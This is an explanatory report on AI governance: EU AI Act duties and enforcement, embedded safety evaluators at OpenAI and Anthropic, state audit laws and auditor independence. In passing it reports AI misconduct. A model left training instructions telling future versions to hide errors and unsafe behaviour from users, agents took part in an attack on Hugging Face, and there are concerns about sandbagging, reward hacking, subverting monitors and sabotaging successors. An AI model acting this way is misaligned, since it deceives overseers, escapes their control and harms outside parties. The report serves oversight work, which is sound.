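For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model in the International Network's first joint test, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

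$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

That is nearly four times the threshold, so the Act presumes systemic risk. A smaller model in the same family, with 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ and falls below the threshold.

For models that use only part of their network for each token, the rule should count only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The smaller parameter count gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ floating-point operations, a third of the threshold. Using the larger count would give $6 \times 10^{25}$ and wrongly put the model above the threshold. The total must also include later training and any computing used to generate synthetic data, so a developer can't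 stay under the threshold by counting only the first training run.

Computing power is easy to measure before anybody has tested a model, but it's an imperfect guide to danger. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, after two years a model just under the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations could match one that would originally have needed $9 \times 10^{25}$. The Commission can update the threshold, and its power to designate models individually matters more as methods improve.

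### What the law requires

*Article 55* of the Act gives developers of these models four additional duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible remedies
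- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can run its own tests. Its AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance if the developer's documents are not enough to establish it. The office must first consult a board of member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

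Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can extend to the weights, the servers that host the model, and everything the developer's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so the company doesn't learn what the evaluators asked. On paper this is much stronger than the American and British arrangements, in which companies agree what to share. When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out some of the best-qualified people, because developers are the main customers for this kind of testing.

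If the Commission finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

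The AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. They do their own assessment and may then release the model without waiting for the AI Office to respond. The Commission may evaluate a model but doesn't have to, so a model can be on sale for years without an official test. The Commission's closest power to a veto, set out in the implementing regulation, is to keep a model off the market temporarily in urgent cases, provided it has already found an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

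### A model's path through the code of practice

A single article sets out the four duties but gives developers little idea of how to carry them out. The practical detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a company that has signed the code plans to release a new model next spring.

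The company starts by identifying risks. It must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks that its model might pose. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In a cyberattack scenario, a criminal group might use the model to break into a hospital's network.

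In the next step, evaluation, the company collects evidence from published research and earlier incidents, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. Its testers should elicit the model's abilities as well as real attackers could, and allow for the possibility that the model is deliberately doing badly. The chapter also calls for lighter tests during development, so that the company doesn't discover a dangerous ability only in the final week.

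The company then compares the results with acceptance criteria it has written itself. It must define tiers of risk, mostly by capability, including at least one that its models haven't reached. METR (2025) has published an example framework based on the code, which includes estimates of when a developer's models will reach higher tiers. The criteria must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. Suppose the company would accept a model that takes over a simulated network in fewer than half of its attempts, and the new model succeeds in three out of ten. The measured rate of 30% is below that limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs up to 65%. A company that took the margin seriously would run more attempts or strengthen its safeguards before going ahead. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed.

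Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, under terms summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security rules. The company gives them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and versions with few safeguards.

One of the two exceptions lets a company skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. The exception spares developers from repeating the outside evaluation for every minor update, but good average scores can hide dangerous behaviour, as the tests of GPT-6 Astra showed.

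The company can also go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it can't find one after an early and genuine search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. An exception like this is probably unavoidable, since Christoph describes the supply of qualified evaluators as thin. But a company that offers poor terms might find nobody willing and still qualify for the exception, unless the AI Office examines the terms closely.

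All this evidence goes into a model report, which explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, what its tests and outside evaluators found, and which safeguards it chose. The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model reaches the market. The Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim version. The public may see only a summary.

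The duties continue after release. The company monitors how people use the model and gives some independent researchers free access for further tests. It must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if it has reason to think its original conclusion no longer holds. It must make a first report of a serious incident within two days if the model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack, so a first report would have been due by 25 July if the code covers that test, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers it.

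### Signatories and everyone else

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories, but no Chinese developers. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code* quotes xAI's complaint that other requirements were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any part of the code, and TechInformed reports that the company considered it too restrictive.

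Meta refused to sign the code but must still meet the legal duties behind it. A developer that doesn't follow an approved code or a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta could write its own procedures, but it would have to show that they achieve what Article 55 requires. The Commission has said that signatories will get more trust, while others can expect more requests for information and will have to provide more detail. When the code took effect, signatories also expected smaller fines, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies did have a strong incentive, but xAI's partial signature and Meta's refusal show that signing was voluntary.

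### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents AI developers in the EU and dealt with the process directly.

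Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among those questioned.

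The summer's breaches soon dominated the discussion. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. On 9 October, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control.

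Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

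Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked a complete picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen said that investigations were possible, which suggests that the "investigation" reported in October was still an exchange of questions and answers. By the end of November, the Commission had not announced a fine, a restriction on any model or its own evaluation under Article 92.

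In the same briefing, Virkkunen called outside testing of very capable models an obligation under the AI Act. That goes further than the text of Article 55, which requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't mention outside testers. The code calls for them, so a company that hasn't signed it could argue that a rigorous internal team is enough, and the Commission would have to decide whether it agreed.

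Whether the Act covers the incidents is also disputed. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. Virkkunen replies that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and Article 55 does mention risks from development.

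OpenAI has a good argument that the exemption covers the research model that took part in the Hugging Face attack, because it never meant to release that model. The argument seems weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, at least if Europeans could already use it, because OpenAI had released it generally two days before the attack began. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the Act has a serious gap, because the test failures of 2026 show that a model can harm outsiders before it reaches the market.

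The AI Office has opened other channels for reporting breaches. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people with inside knowledge and another for companies that build products on somebody else's model. Members of the public can use the general complaints tool, but not to report breaches of Article 55.

### The objections and the missing standards

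Meta and xAI object mainly to the burden, but the safety duties fall on few companies. If a chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching $10^{25}$ operations would take about seven million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A company with that budget can usually afford evaluators, and some of the biggest signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, already had safety frameworks before the code existed. The burden is harder on a small company that the Commission designates below the threshold, or on one that spends most of its money on a single training run.

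Article 55 calls for standardised protocols that reflect the "state of the art", which can be a hard duty to obey when experts disagree about what that is. The joint tests by the AI institutes showed that even government teams could get different results from the same benchmark. A vague duty also favours companies that can pay for lawyers. But a detailed list of tests in the law would have gone out of date quickly, and a developer could have passed them all while ignoring a new danger.

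Harmonised standards should eventually make the duty more precise. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, separately from the ISO/IEC work. A developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. The code helps a signatory demonstrate compliance but doesn't give it that presumption.

In 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems. The work ran late, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public comment only in October 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. None of this work was meant to cover how to evaluate a frontier model, so the code remains the main guide to Article 55.

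The objection about self-assessment is harder to answer. Under the code, a developer writes its own acceptance criteria, runs most of the tests and decides whether its model passes, much as it would under a company framework. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

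Defenders can reply that a declaration carries more weight when a false one can lead to a fine. A developer must also show its reasoning to the AI Office, which a purely voluntary framework doesn't require. But these requirements deter a careless developer only if AI Office staff read the report, notice the weak point and can test it. A developer also has some reason to write loose criteria, because strict ones are easier to violate.

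The AI Office may not have enough people for that. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, counts 40 employees working on AI safety. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The European Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to its scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert by simple majority, and a third of its members can ask the Office to request information, though it may refuse. These experts can help the Commission decide what to investigate, but most have other jobs and can't replace a permanent team with the time to run long tests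 on each new model. Unless the Commission hires many more evaluators, it will have to rely on outside organisations for much of the checking.

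## Outside evaluators inside companies, and audit laws

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol from outside OpenAI in June 2026. It could send requests to the finished model and to a version without safeguards, and read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post about the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had presented such outside tests as a way to confirm safety claims and protect against blind spots.

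An evaluator with that access can learn a lot about how a model responds to her requests, but not whether the company's monitors would catch the model misbehaving inside the company, whether staff act on alerts, or whether a training run rewarded cheating. The Hugging Face breach depended on all three. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues more generally that risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, while outside tests have mostly examined models through external interfaces. It therefore recommends embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the developer over time and can examine its internal systems, records and staff practices.

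OpenAI had already hosted outside evaluators on a small scale. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which a test of the public product would probably have missed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so.

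### The September pledges and the open letter

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Neither promise settled what the evaluators could publish or what would happen if they found something embarrassing.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, published an open letter on these questions six days later. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

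1. Evaluators are independent. The developer doesn't own or govern them, they have no other significant business with it, no payment depends on their findings, and they control what they write.
2. The developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, after a short redaction process limited to a few critical interests. They can also speak directly to the company's board.
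4. The developer can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding doesn't disappear when they reach one.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Some signatories lead organisations, such as Transluce, that would place evaluators inside companies, so they have an interest in generous terms. But the conditions would also restrict these organisations, since an evaluator that sells other services to a developer would not meet the first condition.

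GovAI recommends that outside evaluators start with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. It also recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent problems.

On 22 September, OpenAI published its own list of four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle is that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This delay makes sense for a software flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because keeping that secret doesn't protect anybody outside the company.

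### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first group of embedded assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are quite different.

| Assessor | Main question | First phase | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months | The public, in two reports, after redactions |
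| METR | What misbehaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? | One training run | The public, after redactions |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks on site | The public, except for results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internal activity reveal during training? | Interpretability work with OpenAI's researchers | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some published lessons |

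Apollo's terms are the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will look for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. A concrete reason to look appears in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

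Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim affects how much the second and third are worth. Suppose models complete $n$ internal sessions without a detected attempt at subversion, and monitors would catch a share $d$ of real attempts. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate of attempts is about

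$$\frac{3}{nd}$$

If the monitors were perfect, 3,000 clean sessions would put the upper limit on the rate of attempts at 0.1%, but if they caught only one attempt in ten, the limit would be 1%. A clean history of internal use therefore proves little until someone, preferably someone who didn't build the monitors, has measured how many attempts they catch.

For this work, OpenAI will provide relevant code and datasets, results of reinforcement learning (training that strengthens rewarded behaviour), and the chance to query checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical obstacles, security or intellectual property, but has promised not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

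METR has more freedom within a narrow area. Under OpenAI's terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR can set its own priorities for the chosen training run, sample checkpoints and records of the model's attempts, and see what the monitors flagged. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. There is only preliminary agreement on a second METR assessment, which would cover the monitoring system. This is unfortunate because weaknesses in monitoring would affect how everyone should read the other results.

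Transluce will check OpenAI's tests rather than testing the models directly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a reward without doing the intended task) among the behaviours the tests should capture. If a test set for deception contains only obvious lies, a model could pass it while misleading users by leaving things out. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, including on how test results affect release decisions. That is arguably the most important question for validation, but the first phase does not cover it.

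Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It will use its tools to help OpenAI monitor training, find faults and fix them. This could make models safer, but Goodfire would be poorly placed to certify fixes it helped make.

### How the agreements compare with the letter

OpenAI partly meets the first condition, independence. It doesn't own the four assessors, and it has procedures for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. But it chose all four, and Goodfire would struggle to qualify as independent. According to thezvi, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is a good sign about Goodfire's intentions, but it doesn't change whom its work is mainly for.

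OpenAI does best on the second condition. Four organisations with different methods are more likely to find problems than one. But their assignments barely overlap, so readers may seldom see two teams reach different answers to the same question. If Apollo finds no sign of subversion in the models it examines, METR's results from another training run can't confirm this. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's primary job.

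Evaluators' publication rights vary. Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain which questions it couldn't answer, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a result looks bad. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but Apollo may then describe how the removal weakens the case it presents. This is much better than the summer pilot, where evaluators couldn't independently reveal redactions. But a reader who sees a conclusion without its evidence still has to trust Apollo. Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and one of those models was among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

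Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team had turned off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo would need logs or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. This rule protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and gossip, but it also gives the company some control over facts that may exist only in people's memories. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to attest, and a refusal on an important point would attract attention.

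Protection against retaliation, the fourth condition, is harder to judge because a company can retaliate simply by not renewing an agreement. All these arrangements are pilots, so an evaluator that wants a second phase has a reason to be tactful in the first, whatever the contract says. Employees also have reasons for caution. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, colleagues may now hesitate to volunteer information to an assessor.

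The agreements are weakest on access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo may freely interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. An investigator who sees only formal documents could miss an unanswered message asking whether a test was safe.

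Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts these terms with METR's view that evaluators should ideally have the same access to the codebase and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Tomek Korbak, one of the fired researchers and formerly OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more.

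OpenAI told the public radio network NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most relevant to important safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and request official statements about what they have heard informally.

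The reply is a reasonable defence of starting small, since a company has to protect its secrets and evaluators need time to learn which records matter. Even thezvi welcomes the projects and considers the partners credible. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered so much less than Altman had promised. OpenAI already understood what employee-level access meant, and a competitor had granted something close to it a month earlier.

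### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture details. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

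METR will publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms come close to the letter's third and fifth conditions. The exclusion of model architecture probably matters little when METR is checking how staff respond to incidents, but it might matter more if a design change made a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

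According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both companies initially wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, but Anthropic became more open as talks went on. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication. METR probably had a strong bargaining position, because Anthropic needed a respected evaluator to make its pledge credible.

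Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators make narrow investigations and need permission to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.
- METR's tier adds employee-like access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Some details of such a review could help someone build a weapon, but under second-tier terms SecureBio could withhold those details and still publish its conclusions.

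The other large arrangement is with the consulting company Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the work as evaluating models, red teaming, assessing alignment and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture has staff and experience that a small non-profit can't match, but it also has a commercial reason to want Anthropic to do well. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees. That looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the letter's signatories wanted to exclude.

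Anthropic compared METR's role with that of bank examiners, government inspectors who work permanently inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of established procedure. He argued that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Examiners also have more power than METR, which can only publish. A bank can't ask them to leave, and their agency can order it to change its behaviour.

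### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal safety controls, a board committee and outside scrutiny. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That phrase would cover METR's six people at Anthropic, but apparently also a consultant who spends two weeks reading policies.

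The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding, but a company can't be fined under it for never hiring an auditor. American consumer law does bar deceptive claims, however, so a developer that advertised an independent audit it hadn't had might face action from the Federal Trade Commission. The commission would be much less likely to act against a developer that had hired a weak auditor.

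The accord has already influenced how OpenAI presents its programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI describes those commitments as independent assessments of its safety controls, a description it probably meets. According to thezvi, OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge of employee-like access, which it doesn't meet. A vague national agreement can therefore make it easier to forget a company's more demanding promise.

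### State laws

State legislators have started to make some of these promises compulsory. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That compute threshold is ten times the European Union's, so Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold but well below California's.

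SB 53 requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage because a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

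The law doesn't require an audit. An earlier draft would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Nobody accredits the outside evaluators a developer mentions in its report, and a developer could apparently comply by disclosing that it used none.

The public sees the framework and the release report. California's Office of Emergency Services also receives reports of serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. The law protects employees who report certain dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion,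 so California's penalty would deter such a company mainly through bad publicity unless violations accumulate.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this design. Developers have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to choose their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The approach also produces evidence for later laws. But these checks are still limited. An emergency office that receives only a summary can notice a contradiction or a missing section, but it can't tell whether testers used a weak prompt. Singer and colleagues accept that California will need to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

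Illinois has adopted a framework similar to California's, and its SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. The audits close the largest gap in the Californian model, which lets a developer satisfy the law with its own account alone. Their value will depend on their criteria. If auditors check only whether a company followed its published framework, a company with a lax framework can pass. Judging whether the framework is adequate would require an agreed standard for adequacy, which hardly anyone has yet.

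California's AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would have created a public register of AI auditors at the state's Government Operations Agency. Anyone carrying out an AI audit required by state law would have had to enrol first. The bill would also have restricted auditors' conflicts of interest, required them to give the audited company a report, and let people report auditor misconduct to the agency. It regulated auditors and didn't itself require any developer to have an audit. Enrolment also isn't accreditation, because it doesn't prove that an auditor can find a hidden flaw in a frontier model.

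As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify that a developer had adequately reduced the risks of its AI. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The private bodies would have reported each year to the attorney general and the legislature.

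Many developers would probably have sought certificates, because a defence against lawsuits could be worth far more to them than avoiding a $1 million fine. But if private certifiers compete for customers, the one with the easier test may win them, and its leniency would then make it harder for an injured person to get compensation. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a bad certifier, but might not learn that it was bad until somebody had been hurt.

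ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement, with Attorney General Rob Bonta alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". A company facing such a lawsuit has a strong reason to worry about what an embedded evaluator writes down, since a frank report might become evidence against it. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring such reports from every large developer, so that a company could no longer protect itself by having no evaluator.

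### Grading the depth of an audit

"Independently audited" can mean anything from a week spent prompting a model to a year spent working inside the company. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, an institute for AI auditing. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding framework had 47 co-authors and defined four AI Assurance Levels. These range from a time-limited system audit at the first level to continuous verification at the fourth, which is designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

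The levels grade how confident a reader can be in the audit's result. At a low level, an auditor might accept a training log that the developer supplies. At the highest, she would have to verify that nobody had altered the log, perhaps by comparing it with records from the computing hardware that the developer can't easily change. This takes much more work and wouldn't change the result for an honest company, but it matters because readers can't tell beforehand which companies are honest.

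Researchers have also proposed three levels of model access for evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators see only the model's answers and minimal background information. The middle level adds partial access to the model's workings and substantially more information. The highest level gives full access to the weights and internal activity, along with comprehensive information. This level probably allows the most accurate assessment, and it suits models that are a big step up from their predecessors or whose release depends on the evaluation.

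An evaluator with full access for two days may provide less assurance than one with ordinary access for three months and a good idea of what to look for. Anthropic's tiers also combine access with publication rights, so a first-tier evaluator might do excellent work that the public never sees. A useful label would state separately what the evaluator saw, for how long, how she guarded against deception, and who could block publication. METR, Transluce and SecureBio are early adopters of the AEF-1 standard, which the Forum's letter recommends as an example of terms for evaluations.

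Technology can help with some disputes over access. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff on a testing method in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". An evaluator could use secret questions without worrying that the developer would train on them. Google's researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity and for government tests. The method applies only to tests of the model and doesn't replace interviews with staff, such as an engineer who ignored an alert.

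### The comparison with financial auditing

Companies pay their own financial auditors, so AI audits can still have value when the developer pays for them. But American law restricts the relationship between a company and its auditor, and most of these restrictions were tightened after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. A committee of independent directors hires a listed company's auditor. The auditor can't sell the company certain consulting services or have a direct business relationship with it, and the partner in charge of the audit must change every five years. A public board inspects audit firms.

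AI evaluators have few equivalents of the rules for financial auditors. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for research and engineering. Refusing payment avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR would still lose something valuable if a developer withdrew this support. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit while pursuing a stated public purpose. It also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Apollo might one day sell monitoring to companies whose monitoring it assesses, though this isn't proof of bias. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would be a much clearer problem under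 the rules for financial auditors.

Under a levy, all large developers could pay into a fund according to their revenue or computing power, and a public body could assign evaluators to them. Evaluators' pay would then not depend on their findings, so they would have less reason to please any one developer. They might try to please the public body instead, but that is a smaller worry as long as that body wants accurate reports. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

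Financial auditors can also be sued. Investors who lose money after relying on false accounts can sometimes recover it from the accounting firm, which gives the firm a reason to check carefully. Evaluators who wrongly conclude that a frontier model poses little risk don't yet have a comparable duty to the public. Introducing full liability now could lead them to refuse the work or write reports too cautious to be useful. A non-profit with a few dozen staff can't pay for the damage from a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, and insurers would have little history from which to set a price. Liability for dishonesty and gross carelessness would be easier to bear than liability for every mistake. The developer should remain liable for its product in either case, and SB 813's defence is weak on this point.

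Financial auditors also answer a narrower question than AI evaluators do. They give an opinion on whether accounts are fairly presented under established rules, and another accountant can usually repeat the calculation. An AI evaluator may have to judge whether a model would sabotage its successor, and there may be no record that would reveal a wrong judgment.

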